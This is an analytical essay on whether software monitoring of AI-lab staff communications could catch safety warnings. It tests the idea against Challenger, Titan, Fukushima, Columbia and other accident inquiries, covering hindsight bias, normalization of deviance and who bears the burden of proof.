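# Could automated monitoring of internal communications surface safety warnings inside AI labs?

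## The proposal, and four ways a warning can fail

Automated monitoring of internal communications is the use of software to read what an organisation's staff write to one another, including chat messages, emails, documents and bug reports. Banks have long used it to catch illegal trading. The proposal examined here is to have a program, probably a language model, look for safety warnings in what staff write at companies that build advanced AI systems, and bring those warnings to people who can act on them. A warning here means a statement or observation, available before some harm, that gave a reason to expect it.

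The idea is appealing because, after a catastrophe, investigators commonly find earlier signs that somebody missed or dismissed. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), from a committee of the US National Academy of Engineering, lists examples including two lost space shuttles, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the Concorde crash and the Paddington rail crash in London. If signs like these were in somebody's inbox, software might have found them in time. But a warning can fail in several ways, and finding it adds little if the people in charge already had it. Whether monitoring would help therefore depends first on why past warnings failed.

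### One message, followed along five links

Take an invented case. On a Thursday evening an engineer at an AI company posts this in a team chat channel:

> The script that scores our misuse tests silently drops any transcript over the length limit, which is about a third of the long runs. So the "pass" in the launch doc covers less than it seems to. Maybe it's worth rerunning them before Monday?

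For this to prevent any harm, five things have to happen in order. First, someone has to notice the problem. The engineer noticed because a count looked low, but a colleague had seen the same count a week earlier and taken it for a quirk of the logging. Second, someone has to write it down, and the engineer might as easily have mentioned it over lunch. Third, the message has to reach someone with the authority to delay Monday's launch, which none of the channel's nine members has. Fourth, that person has to believe that the gap is real and big enough to matter, and a busy launch manager could think that two thirds of the runs make a decent sample. Finally, the manager has to act. The manager could believe the whole message and still ship on Monday, with the rerun scheduled for the week after.

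The monitor would read that channel along with the company's other channels, its documents and its tickets. Each alert would be short, with the passage itself, a link to the thread, a sentence on why it may matter and an estimate of how serious it is. It would go to a recipient the company had chosen in advance, such as the head of safety, a board committee or perhaps someone outside the company.

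The software would most directly help with the third link, because it could carry the engineer's message out of a nine-person channel to someone who can stop a launch, without anybody deciding to escalate it. It might also help with the first link by connecting the message with the colleague's odd count and a customer's complaint, revealing a pattern that no person had seen. It would probably weaken the second link, since people who know that software reads their channel may write less in it. The recipient would still have to believe the warning and act on it. An alert can make both somewhat more likely, because it arrives with its evidence and leaves a dated record that the recipient had it, but the proposal gives the software no power to delay a launch.

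Several existing systems look similar but work differently. A speak-up channel is a formal and often anonymous way for employees to report a concern if they choose to. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the National Academy of Engineering's committee studied, also depends on people in aviation choosing to report what went wrong. The monitor would not depend on that choice, which is both its main attraction and the main reason for staff to dislike it. It is attractive because the engineer above was not trying to report anything and would probably never have filled in a form.

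Security tools that look for leaks may read the same messages as a safety monitor, but they look for confidential material leaving the company, and their alerts identify a person whom the company may then discipline. A safety monitor's alert is supposed to identify a hazard. Staff cannot easily tell which of the two a company is running, or whether one has turned into the other, and OpenAI's reported search for leakers gives them a concrete reason to worry. Monitoring AI agents is different from both because the software reads the actions and written reasoning of other software, which has no career to protect and no in-person conversations in which to raise a concern off the record.

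### Where the chain breaks

An *unnoticed* warning is one that nobody recognised as a warning at the time. In late 1941, the Japanese fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor stopped transmitting by radio. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled what an analyst could have inferred from the silence and concluded that it carried considerable information, which people misread at the time. No one had written "the fleet may be sailing to attack" for a program to find, so software would have to infer the danger from the evidence to catch a warning of this kind.

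A warning is *not passed on* when someone recognises it but it never reaches anyone with authority to act. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) retells a hospital case from Boston in May 2003. A five-year-old boy had a seizure after surgery, and a specialist ordered, by telephone, lower doses of medication than the standard protocol required. A neurology resident at the bedside was alarmed by the doses but did not intervene. A doctor from the intensive care unit was also surprised and spoke to the specialist, but left the decision to the specialist. By the time the unit's senior physician arrived, the boy had stopped breathing. People in the room knew about the problem for much of the evening, but hardly any of what they knew was in a form that software could read.

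A warning is *unconnected* when different people or databases hold parts of it and nobody combines them. On July 10, 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to several colleagues about a possible coordinated effort by Osama bin Laden to send students to the United States for flight training. In August, the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had enrolled at a flight school in Minnesota and whom agents suspected of planning a hijacking. Each fact was more significant in light of the other. A program that reads everything looks best suited to this kind of failure, since no employee reads everything.

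A *discounted* warning reaches people with authority, but they judge that it does not require action. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings, the British merchant bank, found that Nick Leeson was running both the trading desk in Singapore and the back office that was meant to check it. They recommended separating the two roles. The investment bank's chief executive, its chief operating officer, the group finance director and the director of treasury and risk all saw the report. Leeson still held both roles in February 1995, when losses of about $1 billion from unauthorised trades destroyed the bank. A monitor that flagged the audit finding to those four executives would have given them no new information.

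Choo, who uses most of these cases, sorts them slightly differently, into blind spots (the information does not fit existing beliefs), risk denial, and structural impediment (rules and roles hinder the response). The first two roughly correspond to unnoticed and discounted warnings. The third is worth splitting here because a program might be able to forward a message stuck in one channel but be poor at assembling a warning scattered over five.

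Real cases do not always fit one category. Choo classes the FBI's clues as a blind spot because senior officials expected any attack to come overseas. On that reading, one person might have seen both facts together and still done nothing. The category also depends on whose authority counts. If a launch manager reads a concern and dismisses it, it is discounted from the manager's point of view and not passed on from the board's. The proposal could therefore still help where managers knew, since an alert could reach people above them. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a reason not to expect too much from this. A US Senate subcommittee found that Enron's board had received more than a dozen red flags and a good deal of information about the dealings that ruined the company, and had explicitly approved many of those dealings.

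### Turner's inquiries and Wohlstetter's noise

The evidence that missed signs precede disasters is fairly solid, and most of it goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) examined three disasters. Turner then studied 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years, and *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) used them to describe what he called an incubation period. An organisation starts out with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions to match. Events that do not fit those beliefs then accumulate, sometimes for years, and nobody recognises their significance. Eventually a triggering event exposes how far the beliefs differ from reality.

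Turner gave four reasons why such events go unnoticed or misunderstood, which *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, sets out in detail:

- People hold wrong assumptions. Their beliefs are rigid, or a "decoy" problem absorbs their attention while a bigger one grows behind it, or they wave away complaints because the complaints come from outsiders.
- Information is hard to handle in a complex situation, where much of it is noise.
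- Breaches of the rules pass without comment because the rules are unknown, ambiguous or out of date.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it emerges.

Turner also asked why available information so often went unused, and these reasons are closer to what a monitor might fix. Sometimes irrelevant material obscured the information. Sometimes it surfaced only at the moment of crisis, or the recipient treated it passively as routine administration or could not put the pieces together. Turner found that disasters commonly developed where several groups, usually in separate organisations, were handling one large, ill-defined problem and each had a different, partial picture of it.

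The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later reduced Turner's answers to five, which Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*. Three match failures described above: people noted the information without fully appreciating it, nobody assembled it correctly, or nobody passed the bad news up to senior managers. The fourth is that the information did not fit the organisation's existing categories. This is one way a sign can go unnoticed, and it is also a problem for software, because somebody has to tell the program what to look for. The fifth is that the information was completely unknown, in which case there was no warning for monitoring to find.

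Turner's work is of limited use for estimating how often a monitor would help, because the incubation period includes, by definition, only events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. A disaster caused solely by a bad response to a warning that everybody recognised would fall outside the pattern, and Turner thought such a case more likely to count as an ordinary accident. The 84 reports are therefore good evidence that unnoticed and unconnected signs are common before disasters, but weak evidence of how common those are compared with warnings that leaders heard and discounted. That comparison matters more to the proposal than almost anything else. Tombs (1990), writing about the fire and explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, extended Turner's remark about outsiders by arguing that managers may treat their own workers as an outside group with no legitimate voice on safety. Where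 they do, a worker's warning can reach the right manager and still be given little weight.

The other classic source, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), examines how the United States could be surprised in 1941 when its intelligence services were reading secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. To explain this, she distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the danger that is really coming, and noise is everything else that arrives with it. Much of the noise at Pearl Harbor was sensible evidence for other possibilities, above all a Japanese attack in Southeast Asia, which officials thought most likely. The signals were also scattered among different agencies. In the foreword, Thomas Schelling adds that there was a "poverty of expectations", because officials were watching for the dangers they were used to.

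The 9/11 Commission (2004), in the chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight*, took up Wohlstetter's point that a signal becomes clear only after the disaster, when everyone knows what it meant. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, in a stream of tens of thousands and probably hundreds of thousands of threat warnings.

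The proposal gives this job to software. The engineer's message about dropped transcripts would sit among thousands of others that also mention a failing test, a gap in coverage or a worry about Monday, and most of those others would come to nothing. The program would have to rank them before anyone knew which one mattered. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low throughout, but the consequences were so large that updated estimates might still have been valuable to decision-makers. By the same reasoning, an alert could be useful without predicting anything, if it raised the estimated probability of a grave outcome from negligible to high enough to justify an afternoon's checking.

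### The argument in six premises

The case for monitoring runs roughly as follows.

1. Before the harm, someone had put the warning in writing.
2. The people with authority to act did not have it.
3. Software can find such warnings at a bearable cost in false alarms.
4. The people who receive an alert would act on it.
5. Staff would go on writing candidly once they knew that software was reading.
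6. Neither staff nor managers would defeat the system.

The first two are claims about history and can be checked against accident reports. The third is technical and depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that contain a warning. The rest are predictions about how people will behave once the system exists. Past accidents provide less evidence on those, because almost none of the organisations involved had such a system.

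All six premises must hold in a given case for the monitor to prevent harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. Then all six hold in about 12% of cases (0.7⁶). The monitor could still be worthwhile if it is cheap and the harms are enormous, but a single damning email makes it seem much more effective than that. The premises also affect one another. If staff stop writing candidly, the fifth premise fails, and so does the first in every later case.

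The second premise looks the weakest. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failure, holds that the people who use intelligence fail more often than those who produce it, so better analytic procedures bring only marginal gains. The CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* reports this view with some sympathy. The 9/11 Commission likewise thought that talk of "connecting the dots" was too narrow and described symptoms rather than causes. If AI companies resemble governments in this respect, improving the supply of warnings would not fix the most common failure. The National Academy of Engineering's committee made a related point about programmes that collect early signs of accidents. Such a programme has to detect, filter and rank the signs, then work out their causes and carry out corrections. A monitor only detects, filters and ranks.

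### Hindsight, and the cases nobody investigates

People who know an outcome tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias is a problem for anyone who tests these premises on past accidents. Kamin and Rachlinski measured it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking participants about a flood precaution. Some decided whether a city should pay to keep bridge tenders on duty through the coming winter. Others learned that a flood had happened and judged whether the city should have paid. In the first group, 24% wanted the tenders, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). In the second, 56.9% thought the city should have paid for them, even though some had received instructions written to counter the bias.

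Hindsight bias is well established. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 published articles on it, and safety experts often name it as an obstacle to learning from accident investigations. It is not uniform, though. In the 2022 experiment behind *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight, but those who judged in hindsight first lowered their estimates by nearly ten points when the experimenters then asked for a foresight judgement. Asking people how things looked beforehand may therefore reduce the bias. In a 2021 study, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what happened, but their ratings of how foreseeable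 the outcome had been went down.

People usually learn of a warning email from an inquiry report, after it has been picked out from everything else that staff wrote that month. This can easily mislead them into thinking that any decent monitoring program would have flagged it. Turner saw inquiries do something similar to whole disasters, turning a messy problem into a well-structured one after the event, and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

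A second distortion comes from the choice of cases. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk technologies, called accident investigations "left censored" because they look at systems that failed and never at similar ones that did not. Suppose a hypothetical company makes 1,000 launches, and an engineer writes down a serious worry before 200 of them. Five launches end in serious harm, all among those 200. An investigator who studies the five finds a written warning every time and may well conclude that the company ignored the obvious. But a manager deciding whether to go ahead with any one of the 200 launches faced a 2.5% chance of serious harm (5 in 200).

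This does not show that the manager was right to go ahead. If delays would have prevented the disasters, delaying all 200 launches is worthwhile whenever one disaster is worse than forty delays, which is easy to believe for some AI systems. But the five investigated cases don't reveal the total of 200, and without it nobody can tell whether the warnings were informative or merely common.

### What to ask of each case

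Four questions make the history usable despite this. Was the warning in writing? Who had it? Would a monitor have flagged it without knowing the outcome, at a setting that did not also flag a large share of other messages? Would flagging it have changed the decision? The third question needs the most care because hindsight can easily bias the answer, and the fourth can rarely be answered with certainty.

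The painkiller Vioxx, made by the drug company Merck, is an example. The warning was in writing. As Choo recounts, a medical journal published a Merck trial in 2000 in which heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people on Vioxx as among those on another drug, naproxen. Merck's chief scientist knew of the danger and had told colleagues by email that the cardiovascular risks "are clearly there". A monitor would very probably have flagged that sentence from that sender. But Merck maintained that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm, and it disputed the methods of later studies. It withdrew the drug only in September 2004, after an outside panel recommended stopping another trial. Merck would most likely have answered an alert in 2000 with the same claim about naproxen.

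In August 1999, the civil aviation security intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator responsible for aviation security, wrote a paper on the danger of a hijacking by bin Laden's network. One of its scenarios was a suicide operation. It is hard to say whether software would have picked out this warning from Clarke's tens of thousands. The analysts judged the scenario unlikely because a suicide hijacking would leave no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a program that read the paper would have found that reason in the same paragraph as the warning.

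## Accidents in which decision-makers heard the warning and discounted it

Merck already had its warning about Vioxx, so an alert would have told the company little. Official investigators have examined three other accidents in which somebody with the power to stop had been warned and carried on: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 and the implosion of the Titan submersible in 2023. At NASA, though, more senior officials had not heard the warning. On the Titan, part of the warning came from an automated monitor that the submersible's operator had installed to give such warnings.

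### Challenger: six months of memos and one long evening

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Neither expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, but by 1985 it was regularly damaging them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced what people wrote and did about it that year:

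- 25 June: Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The main ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to eat into the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each one.
- 31 July: Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. If the same thing happened in a field joint (one that crews assemble at the launch site), he warned, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team.
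- 19 August: Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters. They listed all the earlier damage, recommended faster work on a fix and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.
- 20 August: Lund announced the team.
- 1 October: Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report to his project director, Allan McDonald, with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were constantly delaying the team's work.
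- 10 December: Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request later explained, "Because I was asked to do it."

Thiokol's management responded to Boisjoly within three weeks, but it did not stop flights while the team worked. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix, and he told the rest of the team. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

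On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at 53°F (12°C), more soot had blown past the main rings than on any other flight. In a teleconference between Utah, Alabama and Florida that began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

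Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching at about 11 p.m. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

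The people who made the final decision to launch did not know about any of this. The shuttle programme's manager, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's associate administrator for space flight all told the Rogers Commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the objections. Mulloy thought the O-ring issue belonged to his own level of management and had been settled there. In this report's terms, Thiokol and Marshall discounted the warning and then did not pass it on.

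Challenger therefore supports the proposal more than its reputation suggests. A monitor would almost certainly have flagged the July and October memos, even without hindsight. An alert to Lund or Mulloy would have been useless, and headquarters had already received a briefing that ended with "safe to continue flying". But an alert the night before the launch that sent Thiokol's faxed charts to Aldrich or the launch director might have stopped it, and the launch director testified that it would have. He said so after seven people had died, and hindsight bias should lower confidence in his testimony, but the Commission also thought a launch "highly unlikely" had these officials known everything.

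I would put more weight on what happened to William Lucas, Marshall's director.

On the morning of the launch, Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He did not pursue the matter because he had also seen the signed fax in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation. Aldrich might well have done the same. Lucas did not know that the engineers still objected. They had said so aloud in a room in Utah while the line was muted, so software that monitors written messages would not have picked up their objections.

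### Titan: the sensors recorded the damage

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, sent an inspection report on the first hull to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other directors. The report described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers and small voids) in material cut from the hull's ends. Rush recorded a conversation with Lochridge on 19 January and acknowledged in it that Lochridge had serious concerns about the vessel's safety. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

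Lochridge then complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint. In 2019 an employee found a crack in the same hull, and the director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition. He lost his job too, but the warning had an effect. OceanGate cancelled the expedition and, after further tests, scrapped the hull.

The second hull, which OceanGate finished in 2021, had eight acoustic sensors and sixteen strain gauges. The acoustic sensors monitored the carbon fibre for sounds of cracking. Sounds loud enough to count were called "hits". Thirty hits in one dive would trigger a yellow warning to the pilot, and fifty would trigger a red warning, which meant the pilot was to abort the dive. The strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure, and staff studied those readings after the dive.

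On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity and a jump in strain. Rush inspected the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." According to Coast Guard findings quoted in *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable*, he had concluded that the hull had shifted in its frame, and he ordered no further investigation. The Titan dived again four days later. On 18 June 2023 it imploded, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

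People sometimes describe this as a monitor that worked and an owner who ignored it, which is only half right. The sensors did record the damage. But the alarm never went off on the dives that followed, and the NTSB found several reasons why:

- OceanGate had set the warning levels using earlier hulls and scale models, which it had built by different methods and which made different sounds as they failed.
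- The system did not count hits at the surface, and it was switched off between dives.
- Staff plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. When the NTSB plotted the same readings against depth, the line was straight up to dive 80 and bent at shallow depths on each of the three dives after it.

A monitor for staff messages could fail in the same ways. Its designers might set its threshold using warnings from past accidents, and the next warning might not resemble those. Or the company might have the evidence, but nobody has arranged it to make the change visible.

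A monitor can also make people less careful. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists OceanGate's "excessive reliance" on its hull-monitoring system, and its failure to analyse the data properly, among the primary causes of the disaster. OceanGate had never tested a hull of the final design to destruction, so it did not know what an approaching failure would sound like, but it still relied on the system to determine when to retire the hull. Managers at an AI company could similarly take a lack of alerts as evidence that their staff had no serious concerns.

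Lochridge's report concerned the first hull, not the one that failed, although investigators later found voids and separated layers in both. Any monitor would have flagged the report, but an alert to Rush would have been pointless. The alert would have had to go outside the company, and the OSHA complaint shows that even this might not lead to action. The U.S. Coast Guard said the government missed an opportunity to intervene early because OSHA did not investigate in time and the two agencies communicated poorly.

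### Fukushima: an estimate sent away for study

In the 1960s the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on the one caused by the 1960 earthquake in Chile. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres after a reassessment in 2002, and to about 6.1 metres in 2009. Also in 2002, a Japanese government research body concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where historical records showed none. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima by taking a fault model of an 1896 earthquake and moving it south. It calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

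According to the interim report of the government's Investigation Committee, published in December 2011, engineers presented the estimate on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the assumption behind the estimate was sound. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. The tsunami came four days later, before the society had finished its study. It flooded the site and disabled its power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

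Here the warning was a number in a document, and the responsible executive had it for more than two and a half years. Software could easily have flagged the estimate, which was nearly three times the 5.7 metres that TEPCO was then planning for. The alert would have been news only to the regulator, which might have had the estimate in 2008. But in 2009 TEPCO gave the regulator another estimate, of around 9 metres, based on an earthquake in the year 869. That was also well above the planned height, and the regulator did not order new defences.

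### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the Challenger records, and her answer, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), is not that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She describes a cycle. A sign of danger appears, and the engineers formally acknowledge it. They then review the evidence, find a reason to treat the risk as acceptable, and launch. The shuttle comes back, and the damage that was alarming last time becomes part of the experience against which they judge the next sign. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The Rogers Commission's account of the flights shows how it went:

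| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two main rings | Accepted erosion, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot past main rings, and the first heat damage to a backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and flights continued |
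| April 1985 | A main nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches that had never sealed, and an eroded backup | Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and waived it flight by flight |
| October 1985 | More nozzle erosion, and gas past rings in two field joints | The next top-level readiness review did not mention it |

Each decision looked defensible compared with the one before it, but together they took NASA from a design in which gas should never reach the rings to one in which a main ring could fail completely and the shuttle would still fly. Vaughan stresses that people mostly followed the rules when making these decisions. The Commission was harsher, and criticised Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a manager who thinks a problem is routine has little reason to report it.

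Normalization also changes what an organisation records as a problem. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to his office. A program that searched for anomalies would also have missed it, but one that read Boisjoly's memos would have found it because he described the danger in ordinary words. The recipient of the alert would probably have remembered that several reviews had accepted the erosion, and dismissed the alert. An alert that showed how the accepted amount of damage had grown since 1981 would have been harder to dismiss.

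### Near misses that look like successes

Vaughan's account is a history of one organisation, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of the mechanism experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had made poor decisions before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that only a lucky alignment of the sun kept a fault from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

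*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes another experiment, involving a Mars rover in a dust storm. Participants chose between driving on, with a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure, and stopping to protect the rover. Some also learned that it had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of those without that information.

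The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and nobody's career or life depended on them. Surviving a risk several times is also some evidence that it is smaller than you thought. The experiment limits the role of such evidence by giving everyone the probability, but real managers have to estimate it, and they are right to use their record. Short records are weak evidence, though. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had carried a one-in-nine chance of disaster, a run of 24 successes would still have happened about 6% of the time. The Titan had reached the Titanic 13 times, and with a one-in-five chance of disaster on each dive, 13 successes would have happened about 5% of the time. Two of those dives came after the bang, when the hull was probably already damaged.

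In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley also found that people took more precautions when a description of a near miss emphasised that disaster had almost happened than when it emphasised that disaster had been avoided. The wording of a monitor's alert could therefore affect whether anybody acts on it.

### Who has to prove what

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that flight reviews normally asked engineers to show that it was safe to launch, but that on the eve of Challenger's flight they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe. Lund described the same reversal and said he noticed it only days later. Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not because nobody had the data. He had been trying to get more of it since October.

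The two standards require very different probabilities of disaster. Suppose that losing a shuttle is 200 times as bad as a delay, and that a delay would prevent the loss. Then delaying is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but an objector who has to prove that the launch will fail must show that the chance is close to 100%. In nearly every honest warning, the estimated risk falls between those two figures, so whoever sets the burden of proof largely decides the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. Alerts from a monitor would face the same problem, and they would often start from a passing remark backed by less evidence than Boisjoly's charts.

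Schedule pressure shifts the burden of proof towards the person objecting, because the consequences of stopping are immediate and visible. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have said something about having to wait until April to launch. He explained that he meant Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of launch, after 24 flights without it. Thiokol's senior vice president said the remark did not influence him much, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate's senior leaders let financial shortfalls and customers' expectations take priority over the authority of the person responsible for each dive.

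The Coast Guard concluded that firings and threats of firing at OceanGate discouraged staff and contractors from expressing safety concerns. Witnesses disagreed about this, and some employees told the NTSB that the company encouraged them to speak up. But after two senior objectors had lost their jobs, anyone else with an objection had good reason not to put it in writing.

### Was some of the discounting reasonable?

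Mulloy's argument that night was stronger than many retellings suggest. A flight launched at 75°F in October 1985 had also shown soot past the rings, which seemed to count against temperature as the cause. In laboratory tests, rings had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint. Two tests at 30°F had suggested that a cold ring would still seal in time. Boisjoly had accepted earlier flights in warmer weather, and he told the Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's view and decide against it.

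The evidence available at the time did not support this argument. The two cold tests used a ring in a test fixture, not a real joint. In Thiokol's own bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Erosion in the April nozzle joint had also far exceeded the calculated maximum, which should have weakened confidence in that line of reasoning.

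The managers' biggest mistake was to compare temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, where they saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, so the true odds are somewhat less striking. A program that looked for worried messages would also have missed this pattern, because finding it required someone to think of including the undamaged flights.

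Rush has the weakest defence. OceanGate's calculations predicted that the second hull would survive to about 7,500 metres, and the hull had passed a test at pressure equivalent to 4,200 metres. But one scale model had imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate had stopped testing another at 2,500 because it was about to fail. The company then changed its manufacturing process and never built a model to test the new one. After dive 80, Rush knew about a loud bang and a jump in the readings. He had no practical way to inspect the hull, and he chose to keep diving without knowing whether it was damaged.

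Fukushima is the hardest of the three to judge, and Japanese courts have disagreed about it. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and one colleague in 2025, after the third defendant had died. In a shareholder lawsuit, the same district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed that order in 2025. Experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and the earthquake that struck was far larger than the one in the estimate. In a case against the government, the Supreme Court held in 2022 that a sea wall built to the 2008 figures would probably not have prevented the accident.

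Besides building a sea wall, TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or placed backup power on higher ground while the civil engineers did their work. Neither required anyone to be sure about the 15.7-metre estimate. Further down the coast, the operator of the Tokai No. 2 plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after a new local tsunami estimate, though the work was not quite finished in March 2011. The water reached about 5.4 metres and knocked out one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but the other two kept running, and the operator shut the reactor down safely.

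## Accidents in which the warning was not passed on or not put together

An alert would have told TEPCO's managers and OceanGate's chief executive very little they did not already know. The case for monitoring rests on accidents in which the people in charge lacked the warning, or in which several people each held part of it. Four well-investigated cases appear to fit: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, General Motors' faulty ignition switch, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. A monitor would have had a real chance to help in all four. Its help would have been limited, though, because some people had already heard the warning and set it aside, and some of the evidence was never put in a message.

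### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Analysts who reviewed the launch film the next day had never seen a strike that large. They emailed a clip to hundreds of people at NASA and its contractors. No camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team began working out how bad the damage might be, and they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

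The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three separate requests for pictures:

- 17 January: Bob Page, who chaired the film analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, in person.
- 21 January: Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, by telephone.
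- 21 January: Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, asked Paul Shack, the manager of shuttle engineering at the Johnson Space Center, by email.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. She asked four other managers, none of whom had one, but never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

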